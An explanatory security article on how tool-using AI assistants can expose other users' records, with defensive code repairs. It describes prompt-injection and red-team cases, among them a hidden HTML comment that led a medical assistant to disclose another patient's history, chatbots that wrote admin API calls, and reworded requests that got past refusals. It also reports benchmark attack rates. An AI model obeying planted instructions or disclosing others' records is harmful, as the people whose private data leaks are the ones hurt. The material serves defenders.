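# Security risks of AI assistants that look up personal records in back-end databases

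## How an assistant fetches a user's record

Many companies have a chat window on their website that answers customers' questions about their own accounts, such as the amount of their last bill, the location of a parcel or the time of an appointment. The chat window uses a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model doesn't contain these facts, which are stored in the company's databases and change from day to day, so developers connect it to tools, small internal programs that fetch the facts on request. An assistant consists of the model, the application that runs it and the tools it may call. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "agent" for a system of this sort, in which a model works through a task in several steps and picks from predefined actions such as calling a tool or querying a database.

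The database that holds one customer's records also holds every other customer's, often in the same tables, so a lookup must return only one person's rows. A lookup that fails to do this causes a cross-user exposure, which is the disclosure of one user's data to another user who has no right to it. Ordinary websites with logins have always had this problem, and the checks against it are well known. An assistant adds a component that writes part of the lookup from whatever text it has received.

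At a hypothetical clinic, Dana Whitlock, patient number 4417, logs in to the website, opens the chat window and types "when is my next appointment?" A few seconds later, the assistant replies that it is on Tuesday 15 December at 9:40 with Dr Osei. Dana's question contains no name or patient number, so some component had to turn "my" into 4417. Much of the system's security depends on which component does this.

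### Logging in

Dana's browser first sends a username and password to the clinic's server, which compares them with what it has on file. This step is authentication, which establishes who is asking. NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity, from the US standards agency, defines authentication more narrowly as proving control of something tied to an account, such as a password or a security key. Strictly, then, a match shows only that somebody has Dana's password.

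HTTP, the protocol that browsers use, has no built-in way to connect one request with the next, according to MDN's *Session management*, a guide for web developers. With HTTP alone, Dana would have to send the password again with every request. So at login the server generates a session identifier, a long random value, and records that it belongs to patient 4417. It sends a copy to Dana's browser, which usually keeps it in a cookie and attaches it to each later request. Anyone who gets that value can act as Dana until the session ends, so it has to be secret and too random to guess. Some sites instead keep no session data on the server. They give the browser a digitally signed statement of who the user is, and the server verifies the signature on each request.

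The patient number, by contrast, is a record identifier, the value that selects whose data the system fetches. The clinic prints it on letters, receptionists read it out over the phone, and anyone who knows that Dana's number is 4417 can guess that 4418 belongs to someone else. Knowing a record identifier should not give a person access to the record. The *Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for developers, gives the example of a bank customer who changes the account number in a web address from 901 to 523. If the other account's transactions appear, the bank has checked that the customer logged in but not that account 523 is theirs.

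Authorisation determines what a person may see or do. Checking whether a user may open a particular record is called object-level authorisation. Longer, more random account numbers are harder to guess, but OWASP considers them insufficient on their own and recommends that the server check access on every request.

### What the model receives and writes

Dana's question reaches the clinic's application along with her session cookie. The application uses the cookie to look up her session and finds her ID, 4417. Up to this point, the assistant works like any other website.

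Next the application assembles a prompt, the text it will send to the model. Microsoft's *LLM Prompt Injection Considerations With Tool Use* (2024), which draws on its engineers' work for customers in several industries, lists what tends to go in: past conversation, information about the user, definitions of the tools, instructions on how to fill them in, and finally the question. A tool definition is a short piece of structured text. The clinic's might look like this:

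```json
{
  "name": "get_appointments",
  "description": "List a patient's upcoming appointments.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "patient_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The patient's number"
      },
      "from_date": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Earliest date to include"
      }
    },
    "required": ["patient_id", "from_date"]
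  }
}
```

The developer wrote all of it and chose to have the model fill in the patient number. Developers can easily make that choice without noticing. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, includes fetching account details "for a given user ID" among its first examples of a tool, and the security firm Quarkslab gave its deliberately flawed medical assistant a tool whose only argument was `patient_id`.

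The model reads the prompt and responds with a tool call:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_01",
  "name": "get_appointments",
  "input": {
    "patient_id": "4417",
    "from_date": "2026-12-05"
  }
}
```

The model selected the tool and both arguments. The application had put the date and the user details in the prompt, and the model took the date and the patient number, 4417, from there. The `id` only matches the eventual result to this call. Nothing in the format ties the patient number to Dana's session, so if 4418 had appeared elsewhere in the prompt, the model might have written that instead.

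OpenAI offers a strict setting that makes the model's arguments fit the definition. This helps catch malformed calls, but a call for patient 4418 fits the definition as well as one for patient 4417. The application can tell the two apart because it has both the session's patient number and the model's. It can refuse the call if the numbers differ, or ignore the model's number and use the session's.

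The model's number should be treated with caution because the model receives the developer's instructions, Dana's question and the contents of a fetched document as one run of text. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, traces many of the weaknesses of these applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. Direct prompt injection is a user's message that makes the model depart from its developer's instructions. Indirect prompt injection is text in a document, email or database row that the model reads and treats as an instruction. Because the model also writes the tool call, either kind of injection can change the tool named in the call or the number it contains.

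### From the tool call to the database

So far the database has not been touched. The tool call is a proposal in text, and ordinary code has to carry it out. "The model never runs anything on its own," states Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the documentation for that company's models. The round trip goes like this:

1. The application sends the model the conversation and the tool definitions.
2. The model responds with a tool call and stops.
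3. The application's code reads the tool's name and arguments and runs the matching function.
4. The application sends the model the earlier messages again, with the tool call and the function's output added.
5. The model either writes its answer or proposes another call, in which case the application goes back to step 3.

The model receives the function's definition and output, but never its code. A few tools, such as web search, run on the model provider's own servers, but Anthropic says the vast majority of tool traffic involves code that the customer writes and runs. A clinic's appointment lookup would normally be of that kind. For these tools, the developer fully controls what happens between the model's proposed call and its execution. Code at that point can apply a fixed rule that no chat message can override, but if nobody has written such a rule, a bad call will run.

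In the clinic's case the function runs a query that the developer wrote in advance, with blanks for the values:

```sql
SELECT starts_at, clinician
FROM appointments
WHERE patient_id = ? AND starts_at >= ?
```

The developer fixed the table, the columns and the conditions. The tool's code fills the first blank with a patient number and the second with a date. The query returns any matching rows, whether the patient number came from the session or from the model.

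Programs usually connect to a database through a service account, an identity that belongs to the program and often has access to every user's data. If the clinic's tool connects this way, the database receives the same credential whether the request is for Dana's record or another patient's, and it will return either one. The comparison in the application is then the only barrier. Without it, the tool becomes a confused deputy, a program with broad permissions that can be controlled by someone who lacks them. The alternative is a delegated token, a credential that lets a program act for one named user within stated limits. With Dana's token attached, the service in front of the database can determine that Dana may not access 4418, provided somebody has written that rule.

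Du and Chan (2024), both at Google, describe a complete lookup of this kind in *How to build user authentication into your gen AI app-accessing database*, using an assistant for a fictitious airline as their example. The passenger logs in and the application receives an authentication token. When the assistant needs the passenger's tickets, the application attaches the token to the header of the tool's request, which the model does not write. A separate retrieval service extracts the token, has the authentication service verify it, and gets back a user ID. It puts that ID, which the model never sees, into a pre-written query and returns only the matching rows.

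In the clinic example, the login system would determine who "my" refers to, and the model would identify only that the question is about appointments. Du and Chan present a design and a working demonstration, but they report no attempts to break it. Still, the argument for the design does not depend on how any particular model behaves, because the model never supplies the ID and so cannot supply the wrong one.

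The database returns Dana's row to the function, which hands it to the application. The application passes the row to the model, which turns it into a sentence that the application sends to Dana's browser. Checking access at this stage is late, because a user can often extract a row once it is in the model's input. NIST notes that people can extract database rows meant only for a general summary simply by asking. An instruction in the prompt to keep other patients' details private is therefore weaker protection than leaving those details in the database.

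### Who might cause an exposure

An anonymous visitor has no session. The clinic may well want its assistant to tell such visitors the opening hours, which is fine. But if the same assistant runs on a public page with the same appointment tool, the application has no patient number of its own to compare with the model's, so it has to refuse every record lookup. If it runs the tool anyway, the tool fetches whichever record matches the number the visitor typed into the chat.

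Once a customer has logged in, the login page does no further checks on them. OWASP describes access to another user's resources as an especially common weakness among those that logged-in users can exploit. At the clinic, the attacker could be a patient who got a neighbour's number from a misdelivered letter. They can try direct prompt injection, but they may not need it if the object-level check is missing.

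An outsider who never opens the chat window can also attack the assistant by writing text that it will read. A clinic receives a lot of text from strangers, including referral letters, emails and the "reason for visit" box on a booking form. Suppose a receptionist asks the assistant to summarise a letter that contains an indirect prompt injection. The tool calls that follow run under the receptionist's session, and receptionists may open every patient's record, so a check of the user's right to see the record would pass. The outsider would still need a way to get the data out of the clinic. NIST points out that many such attacks harm the assistant's main user.

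It is hard to say how much weight to give this third case. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners put prompt injection first in OWASP's list of risks for the third year running, while recorded incidents remain relatively few. The ranking reflects professional judgement about danger, so it is poor evidence of how often prompt injection, rather than an ordinary missing check, exposes a record.

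The fourth person is an honest user hit by a fault. Dana asks the usual question and gets another patient's appointment, because the application mixed up two sessions or reused a stored answer. Moia and colleagues cite a real case in which a problem in ChatGPT's open-source components leaked the names, email addresses and payment details of active users. They also warn that sharing a model deployment among many users risks unintended leaks, and that separate instances can be safer but cost more. OWASP holds that threats to access control typically need malicious intent to be fully realised, which is probably right for most of them. Tests should still cover faults as well as attacks, because a fault of this kind can disclose a record to someone who was not looking for it.

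### Where a check can be missing

Dana's request passes through seven steps at which a developer can leave out a check.

| Step | Value that matters | Where it comes from | Check that can be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Password or other proof | The user | The server verifies it before creating a session |
| Message arrives | Session identifier | Browser | The application rejects unknown and expired sessions |
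| Prompt assembled | Conversation and user details | Application | The application loads only what belongs to this session |
| Tool call | Patient number | Model, or session | The tool confirms that this user may open this record |
| Connection to the database | Credential | Application | The database limits which rows the user can reach |
| Query | Query text and values | Tool's code | The code keeps the values separate from the query text |
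| Answer delivered | Reply | Model | The application returns it only to the session that asked |

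## When the model chooses whose record to fetch

Suppose the clinic's developers get everything right except the check on the patient number in the tool call. Dana logs in as patient 4417 and types "show me the appointments for patient 4418". The model copies 4418 from the request into the tool call, and the tool runs the query. Dana can now see another patient's appointments, even though every component worked as its developer intended.

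This exposure arises because the model fills in the record identifier and the tool doesn't compare that identifier with the logged-in user. Changing either of these design choices removes the exposure. Adding a sentence to the prompt that tells the model to fetch only the user's own record looks easier.

### Quarkslab's medical assistant

Quarkslab tested that sentence on FailMed AI, its deliberately flawed assistant. The system had a login page, a dashboard, a chat window and a small database of invented patients. It used claude-3-haiku-20240307, a model Anthropic released in March 2024. The tester logged in as John Doe, patient 1. The server accepted chat messages only from logged-in users, so authentication worked throughout.

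The lookup function took a patient number and passed it to a helper function, which fetched that patient's details from the database. The helper used a pre-written query with a blank for the number, so an attacker could not have altered the query itself. But neither function checked the session, so the helper filled the blank with whatever number the model wrote.

In the first round, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) described a helpful medical assistant and named the lookup tool, but it didn't limit whose records the model could fetch. John asked for another patient's history by number and got it. This hardly counts as tricking the model, because it had no instruction to withhold the record from him.

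Quarkslab then added a sentence to the system prompt that limited the model to the logged-in patient's records. John sent the same request, and it failed. A developer who stopped testing here would probably have thought the problem was fixed.

In the next test John gave the assistant an HTML file that looked like a short report on a diabetes study of ten patients. The file also contained a comment, which a browser doesn't display, saying that the analysis required patient 2's full history. The model read the comment, fetched patient 2's record and printed it, even though the new rule was still in the prompt. This was an indirect prompt injection, though a slightly unusual one, since the attacker was the user himself.

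The rule was also weak because the published system prompt doesn't give the logged-in patient's number. Unless the application put that number elsewhere in the conversation, the model had to apply a rule about the current patient without a way to identify that patient.

Quarkslab offered two repairs, both in the tool. Adapted to the clinic's appointment lookup, they look like this:

```python
# Repair 1: keep the argument, but compare it with the session
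def get_appointments(patient_id, from_date):
    if int(patient_id) != session["patient_id"]:
        return {"error": "not authorised"}
    return fetch_appointments(session["patient_id"], from_date)

# Repair 2: remove the argument
def get_appointments(from_date):
    return fetch_appointments(session["patient_id"], from_date)
```

Here `session` is the server's own record of who is logged in, which the model cannot write to. However, if the application copies the patient number into `session` from data the browser sent, an attacker can change the number in that data. Quarkslab repeated the hidden-comment attack against the repaired tool, using the original, weaker system prompt, and the application denied the request.

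The comparison uses `int()` because the tool definition declares the patient number as text, while the session may store it as a number, and Python treats the text "4417" and the number 4417 as different values. A developer who forgets the conversion will lock every patient out of their own record. That error is safer than exposing other patients' records, and someone will notice it on the first day.

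Removing the argument is the simpler repair, but it only works for assistants whose users each have one record. A parent who manages appointments for two children has to be able to say which child, so the model needs an argument to fill in. The tool then has to check the record number against a list of the records this parent may open. The same check would work for a receptionist, whose list would be much longer.

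The experiment is a single demonstration, with no success rates, on a system that its makers designed to fail. A newer model might well ignore the comment in the HTML file, which would make the attack harder. The repair would work either way, because it lets the tool fetch only the logged-in patient's rows, whatever the model writes.

### The confused deputy

Quarkslab classifies the flaw as a confused deputy. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had to save statistics on how people used the programming language to a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in that directory.

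The company's billing information was also in SYSX. A user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the name of the debugging file. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing information with debugging output.

Hardy traced the trouble to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources". It should have used the user's permissions for the user's output and Tymshare's for the statistics, but when it opened a file, it could not specify which it was relying on. The clinic's tool has the same problem when it looks up Dana's record through a service account.

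The compiler's output code was correct when the programmers wrote it. Hardy notes that it became wrong later, when Tymshare gave the compiler extra permission so that it could record the statistics. Something similar could easily happen at a clinic. A lookup function written for the reception desk can safely accept any patient number, because receptionists may see every patient's record. If a developer later connects that function to a chat window for patients, it becomes insecure even though its code hasn't changed.

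Tymshare's first remedy let the compiler state which of its two authorities it was using. Some programs soon turned out to need more than two, and the system grew complicated. Hardy objected more generally to using separate mechanisms to tell a program which file to use and to authorise it to use that file. He argues instead for capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorise the program to use it. By this standard, comparing the model's number with the session is a patch, because the number identifies the record, the session authorises access, and a line of code has to connect them. Removing the argument comes closer to what Hardy wanted, because the session then both identifies the record and authorises access to it.

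The problem at Tymshare involved no language model and no persuasion. A smarter compiler would not obviously have fixed it, because letting users choose the file for debugging output was a legitimate feature.

### The same flaw in ordinary APIs

Web developers call this flaw broken object-level authorisation or, in older usage, insecure direct object reference (IDOR). It is common in APIs, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests. OWASP ranked it first among API risks in both 2019 and 2023, according to Auth0's *How Fine-Grained Authorization Solves Critical API Security Risk*. OWASP's entry, *API1:2023 オブジェクトレベル認可の不備 (Broken Object Level Authorization)*, rates the flaw as widespread and easy to exploit. It explains that servers usually don't fully track what each client is doing and instead rely on identifiers in the client's requests to determine which object to open.

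The remedy is also familiar. Besides the access check on every request, a summary of the entry, *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization*, advises developers to use identifiers stored in the session rather than ones the client sends. This advice predates the experiment and matches Quarkslab's second repair.

In an assistant, the model takes the place of the client. I suspect part of the danger is that the model's calls look trustworthy because they come from inside the company's own application. A developer who would always check an account number from a browser may therefore accept one from a model without checking it.

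### When the model composes the whole request

FailMed AI limited the model to one function. *The Chatbot That Called Our Admin API*, by the security firm AppSec Labs, describes a looser design that the firm found while assessing a client's customer-support chatbot. The chatbot could answer customers' questions about their own accounts. The model composed whole web requests to the company's internal APIs, rather than choosing from a fixed set of tools, and the server carried them out with no access control in between.

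The testers first asked for their own account details. The model wrote a request to the address for user details with the right customer number, and the server returned the correct details. They then asked for their details again and also asked for the full list of users. The model wrote two requests. The second went to an administrative address that exports every user, and the server carried it out. When the testers named an internal address in the payments system, the server tried to fetch that too.

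The export was possible because an ordinary customer's session could reach an administrator's function. Comparing account numbers would not have stopped it, because the request contained no account number. A developer would first have to replace the free-form requests with a short list of permitted functions, and then add an object-level check to each function that takes an identifier.

AppSec Labs' *When the AI Builds Your API Call* describes a second case, a document-management system in which a model translated users' questions about document contents into internal API calls. One of the arguments was the identifier of the documents' owner. An attacker used direct prompt injection to make the model write a search for the administrator's documents, including sensitive ones. The system passed the search to the backend unchanged, and the attacker received documents they should not have been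 able to access. AppSec Labs describes this as a new version of IDOR in which the input comes from a model.

The firm recommends validating every parameter on the server, including those a model wrote, and putting a layer with clear rules between the model and the backend. It also recommends filtering prompts for signs of injection, but that would have done little to protect the support chatbot, because the testers had asked for the list of users in plain language.

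Both accounts are short and don't identify the clients or the models, and AppSec Labs sells this kind of assessment. The accounts show that the flaw has turned up in companies' own systems as well as in a laboratory exercise, but not how common the design is.

### Whether a better prompt is enough

A developer might reply that FailMed AI ran on an old model with a one-sentence prompt, and that a good model with a careful prompt would refuse. Several measurements published in 2025 are useful here because they separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model, although the models tested are all now out of date.

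*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models work with customer records. The Salesforce team filled two of the company's customer-management systems with invented data, one for a firm that sells to businesses (29,101 records) and one for a firm that sells to consumers (54,569 records). The models could search the records with two query languages. Most of the tasks were ordinary office work, but each system also had 240 requests that a model should refuse. A third were for other customers' private information, such as phone numbers or order details, and the rest were for internal business figures or confidential company knowledge.

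A separate model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response was a refusal or otherwise showed awareness that the information was confidential. The researchers ran the test with their standard prompt, then with one that explicitly told the tested model to decline requests for sensitive information. They also measured how many legitimate customer-facing tasks the tested model completed under each prompt. The results below are percentages for single requests to the business-to-business system.

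| Model | Refused, standard prompt | Refused, confidentiality prompt | Tasks completed, standard prompt | Tasks completed, confidentiality prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0 | 62.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 | 37.5 | 18.1 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 34.2 | 12.2 | 9.5 |
| o1 | 0.4 | 24.2 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4 | 24.2 | 38.8 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.4 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 10.6 |
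| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0 | 1.7 | 20.6 | 22.5 |

With the standard prompt, refusals were almost non-existent, at 0.4%, or one request in 240. The confidentiality prompt helped a lot, but even GPT-4o mini, the model that refused most often, refused fewer than two-thirds of the requests. GPT-4o mini was also one of the weakest models at the actual work. Gemini 2.5 Pro, easily the strongest at the work, refused about a quarter of the requests. The prompt helped less in longer conversations, where GPT-4o mini's refusal rate fell to 47.9%.

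Huang and colleagues stress that greater confidentiality meant fewer completed tasks, but the results in the table are mixed. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed somewhat fewer tasks, several models barely changed, and Llama 4 Maverick improved. A model can also fail to refuse without disclosing a record. If it searched for a customer's phone number and didn't find it, that would count as a failure here, although nothing leaked. So the numbers are a poor estimate of how much data would have leaked, but they are decent evidence that a rule in the prompt doesn't reliably produce refusals.

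Most of those requests were blunt. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM, 2025) tested a more cunning customer. It built on tau-bench, a benchmark in which one model plays a customer and another plays a service agent with written company rules and a simulated database. The attacker consisted of several cooperating model components. One identified the company rules that stood in the way, one planned a false story, one listed the facts to avoid mentioning, and one held the conversation.

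The highest figures come from 20 airline cases, in which the attacker got GPT-4o to break a rule in 70% of attempts, compared with 42.5% for a customer with no strategy. But these cases involved things like cancelling a ticket that didn't qualify, which costs the airline money without exposing anyone's data.

The 30 retail cases are closer to the clinic's problem. The researchers added a rule that the agent must authenticate the customer before any sensitive action, and gave it a tool for doing so, but nothing outside the model enforced the rule. GPT-4o did fairly well. The attacker succeeded in 2.5% of attempts, and at least once in four tries in two of the 30 cases. Against Qwen2.5 70B, an open-weight model, the attacker succeeded in 31.7% of attempts, and at least once in four tries in 14 of the 30 cases. Even the customer with no strategy got past Qwen in 18.3% of attempts. An application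 that refused to run the sensitive tools before authentication would have reduced all these figures to zero, barring bugs.

Nakash and colleagues also tried strengthening the prompt. They told the model that the company's policy outranks the customer's requests, repeated the full policy before each reply, or repeated only the parts relevant to the request. Repeating the relevant parts worked best, but in the airline cases an attacker with four tries still succeeded more than 80% of the time, averaged over five models. The attacker knew the company's full policy, which real customers may not.

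*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition for human attackers held in March and April 2025. Gray Swan AI, a security firm, hosted it online and offered $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break rules in 44 simulated deployments, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. In one successful attempt, a user of a medical assistant got it to look up another patient's records and disclose them, much as John did with FailMed AI.

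Direct attacks breached confidentiality in 7.8% of user sessions, and indirect attacks did so in 29.8%. A session could include several attempts, which is presumably why these rates are so much higher than the roughly 3% of all attempts that succeeded. The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. Most of the models broke the rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries. More capable models were only slightly more robust, if at all. For instance, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but differed substantially in how often attacks worked.

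### Newer models under attack

Models have improved a great deal since then. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack got through to Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. In Gray Swan's 2026 test, the attack success rate with 15 attempts was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, says this test replaced the one built from the 2025 competition because Claude models had almost stopped failing the old one. The two tests use different attacks, so the figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 aren't directly comparable.

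OpenAI's results follow the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by the company's automated attacker and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

These rates are low, but an attacker can try more than once. If attempts on Opus 4.5 had been independent, each with a 4.7% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts would have been 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The benchmark found 63%, so some scenarios must be much harder to break than others. Repeated attempts therefore help the attacker less than the calculation implies, but they still help. A comparison in the tool's code, by contrast, gives the same answer however many times the attacker tries.

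Agents do much worse in tests where the attacker acts like a dishonest customer. In the customer-service part of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), direct attacks on an agent running GPT-5.4 succeeded 64.7% of the time. Misrepresenting the company's policy was among the most effective approaches. Agents that served honest customers about equally well differed greatly in how often attacks on them succeeded, so a company can't judge an agent's security by how well it serves customers.

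*TACT-Bench* (2026) uses an attacker that adapts over a conversation averaging nearly nine user messages. Its attacks appear to have succeeded in about 28% of 149 tasks against Claude Opus 4.8 and about 36% of 153 tasks against GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models are from the same generation as those with the very low injection rates.

A likely explanation is that the two kinds of test measure different weaknesses. Developers have trained models to recognise text meant to override their instructions, but a customer who claims to be calling for an elderly mother isn't trying to override them. The claim might be true, and a helpful agent should sometimes believe it. However, the overall rates cover many kinds of forbidden action, so the rate for disclosing another customer's record could be higher or lower.

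The choice of model to play the attacker also affects the score. *FraudBench* (2026), a test of banking agents, used the small model GPT-5.4 Nano as the fraudulent caller rather than a heavily safety-trained model such as Claude Fable 5. Such models often declined to play a fraudster, which would have made the agents under test look more secure than they were. A company that tests its own assistant with a simulated attacker could overestimate the assistant's security in the same way without noticing.

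### Mistakes without an attacker

Models can fail to complete routine tasks correctly and safely even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In a study for the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea, Baek, Noh and colleagues gave three unnamed models 12 such tasks, including refunds, delivery enquiries and technical support (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026). Each institute ran all the tasks in its own test environment. Between 15% and 58% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the environment and the set of tasks.

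In Singapore's environment, one model handled data safely in all 60 of its runs on Singapore's six tasks, but in only 33 of 55 runs on Korea's six tasks. Baek and colleagues took care not to credit a model with safety when it had never reached the risky step, since an agent that fails to send an email, for instance, can't leak anything in it.

Comparing record identifiers would not have prevented many of these failures, because the agent was entitled to read the file but then passed on too much of it, such as a password in a colleague's handover notes. The model's judgement matters in these cases, so a better model helps. Deciding whether Dana may open record 4418 is much simpler, and ordinary code can do it.

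No model can avoid some mistakes, because it never receives the information it would need. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from tau-bench, a benchmark whose simulated shop has a tool that finds a customer by name and postcode and returns the first match. No two customers in the original benchmark shared both, so the first match was always the only one. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode to 87 tasks, and ran 13 earlier models on them.

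When the other customer came first in the database, the models disclosed that customer's data in about 92% of conversations. In about a quarter, they changed the wrong customer's account or used the wrong customer's payment method. Two of the newest models in the study, tested on 40 of the tasks, also changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five. When the rightful customer came first, the 13 earlier models made neither mistake.

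In a separate experiment with the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the researchers varied what a search revealed about a second matching record. When the result included a count of two, these models always opened the second record and then did not act, while most of the earlier models went ahead with the record they had. When the search returned one record with no sign of another, the newest models acted in 93% to 100% of runs.

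Zhao and colleagues prove that this isn't a matter of skill. Take one situation with a single matching record and another with two, and suppose that everything the agent is allowed to look up returns the same results with the same probabilities in both. Then the agent's probability of acting before it asks the user anything is also the same in both. If the results differ a little, the two probabilities can differ by no more than

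|P₁(act) − P₂(act)| ≤ d(T₁, T₂),

where T₁ and T₂ are the distributions of what the agent sees in each situation, and d is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. An extra instruction in the prompt doesn't escape the limit. The researchers tried one that restricted the agent to what the user's words authorised. It made most agents much less willing to act when there was only one record, but they were still about as willing to act with two records as with one.

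The same reasoning applies to Dana's request. If the prompt contains no verified information about who is logged in, a request for patient 4418's appointments looks the same whether it comes from Dana or from patient 4418, so even the best possible model can't answer one and refuse the other. Putting the verified patient number in the prompt would let the model tell them apart, but an application that has that number can check it against the requested number without the model.

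Zhao and colleagues tried three other lookups for the shop. Returning every match reduced wrong changes, but the models still leaked the other customer's data in 30% to 39% of conversations, often because they read both profiles to work out which was which. Hiding part of each address cut those leaks to 7.6%. But it also led the models to read out the candidate addresses and ask the customer to choose, which revealed the other customer's street in almost two thirds of the conversations where this could happen.

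The lookup that worked returned no customer until the user gave a street address, which the server checked against its records. Wrong changes and leaks fell to zero, as the design guarantees when users are truthful and know their own street. The models completed 66.5% of tasks with this check, compared with 66.0% when only one customer matched, so the check did not reduce task completion. Anyone else who knew the customer's name, postcode and street could also get into the account, so the researchers say a real deployment needs authentication as well.

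## Session, conversation and account identifiers

Both of Quarkslab's repairs take the patient number from the session, so they work only if the session belongs to the person who is typing. A chat request usually carries other identifiers as well, and a developer can easily trust the wrong one. Dana's request might look like this:

```http
POST /chat
Cookie: session=q7Vd3kXw9sLr2mTzB8nYfA

{
  "conversation_id": "20881",
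  "account_id": "4417",
  "message": "when is my next appointment?"
}
```

The session identifier in the cookie shows that the request comes from a browser in which Dana has logged in. The application uses the conversation identifier, 20881, to find the chat to continue and load its earlier messages. The account identifier refers to a person. At the clinic, it is the patient number, which is also the record identifier in lookups.

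Only the session identifier is a secret. OWASP considers it equivalent to the strongest authentication method the site used, for as long as the session lasts. If Dana logged in with a password and a fingerprint, a thief who has the session cookie can act as Dana without either.

The other two identifiers are easily exposed. Many chat applications put the conversation identifier in the web address, so it appears in browser histories, server logs and any message into which Dana pastes the link. The patient number is not secret either, and an email address used as an account identifier is even easier to find. Knowing either identifier should therefore not be enough to gain any access.

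| Identifier | What it does | Who may come to know it | What it should grant by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | Shows that someone logged in | The user's browser and the server | Whatever the user may do, until the session ends |
| Conversation | Finds a chat | Anyone who sees a link or a log | Nothing |
| Account | Names a person | Relatives, colleagues, receptionists | Nothing |

For the conversation identifier, this means that the application has to check who owns the chat before loading it:

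```python
def load_conversation(conversation_id):
    chat = find_conversation(conversation_id)
    if chat is None or chat.patient_id != session["patient_id"]:
        return {"error": "not found"}
    return chat
```

The function returns the same error for a chat that doesn't exist and for one that belongs to somebody else, so an attacker can't use it to find out which chats exist. Some developers forget to check conversation identifiers, as happened with the chatbot of the train operator Eurostar. The account identifier needs even less code, because the developer can apply Quarkslab's second repair and remove `account_id` from the request.

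### An account number that anyone could change

*As Strong As Your Weakest Parameter*, by the security firm Praetorian, describes a chatbot whose developers trusted the account number sent with requests. Praetorian calls the chatbot InternalAssistant and doesn't name its owner. Only logged-in users could reach it. A filter scanned their messages for signs of prompt injection, and the system prompt instructed the model to refuse certain requests and protect sensitive information. The requests carried the account number in a parameter called `account_id`, and the account numbers were consecutive.

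The testers set `account_id` to each value from 1 to 57 and sent the same message, asking for a long summary of the user's previous conversations. Because a model's answers vary, they sent the message five times for each value, for 285 requests in total. The chatbot returned conversation summaries for many of the values, and some contained users' names and other personal information.

The chatbot declined direct requests for the conversation history, so the testers presented the request as an exercise in analysing the user's questions. Praetorian reports that the reworded request produced detailed summaries for every account number tested, including things the users had written.

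A better filter would have had trouble here because a user who wants a summary of their own chats and an attacker who wants someone else's can send exactly the same words. The difference was in `account_id`, which was outside the message that the filter examined. Praetorian similarly argues that prompt-injection testing would not have found the flaw unless testers also examined how the application connected to the model.

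With FailMed AI, the model put the wrong patient number in a tool call. In Praetorian's case, the request already contained the wrong number, so a rule about the model's tool calls might not have caught it. The application needed to check the number against the session before fetching any history for the model to summarise.

A model instructed to write at least 400 words about earlier conversations may invent some if it finds none, and Praetorian doesn't describe comparing the summaries with the stored chats. The names and personal details make a real exposure likely, but the claim that every account number returned genuine history is less certain.

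### How long it takes to guess a session identifier

Unlike a patient number, a session identifier should take so many guesses to find that nobody could finish. Karnes, in *Insufficient Session ID Length*, a page on OWASP's website, bases the calculation on three quantities:

- B is the number of random bits in the identifier, so there are 2^B possible values.
- S is the number of sessions that are live at any moment.
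- A is the number of guesses the attacker can make per second.

Each guess has a probability of S / 2^B of matching some live session. On average the attacker needs 2^B / S guesses, which takes

T ≈ 2^B / (A × S) seconds.

Suppose a large site has 100,000 live sessions and an attacker makes 10,000 guesses a second. If session identifiers have 64 random bits, the attacker would need about 585 years on average to guess a valid one. With 32 bits, it would take about 4 seconds. Guessing Dana's session in particular would take 100,000 times as long, because only one identifier would match.

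| Random bits | Expected time to hit any of 100,000 sessions | Expected time to hit one particular session |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.3 seconds | 5 days |
| 48 | 3.3 days | 890 years |
| 64 | 585 years | 58 million years |
| 128 | about 10²² years | about 10²⁷ years |

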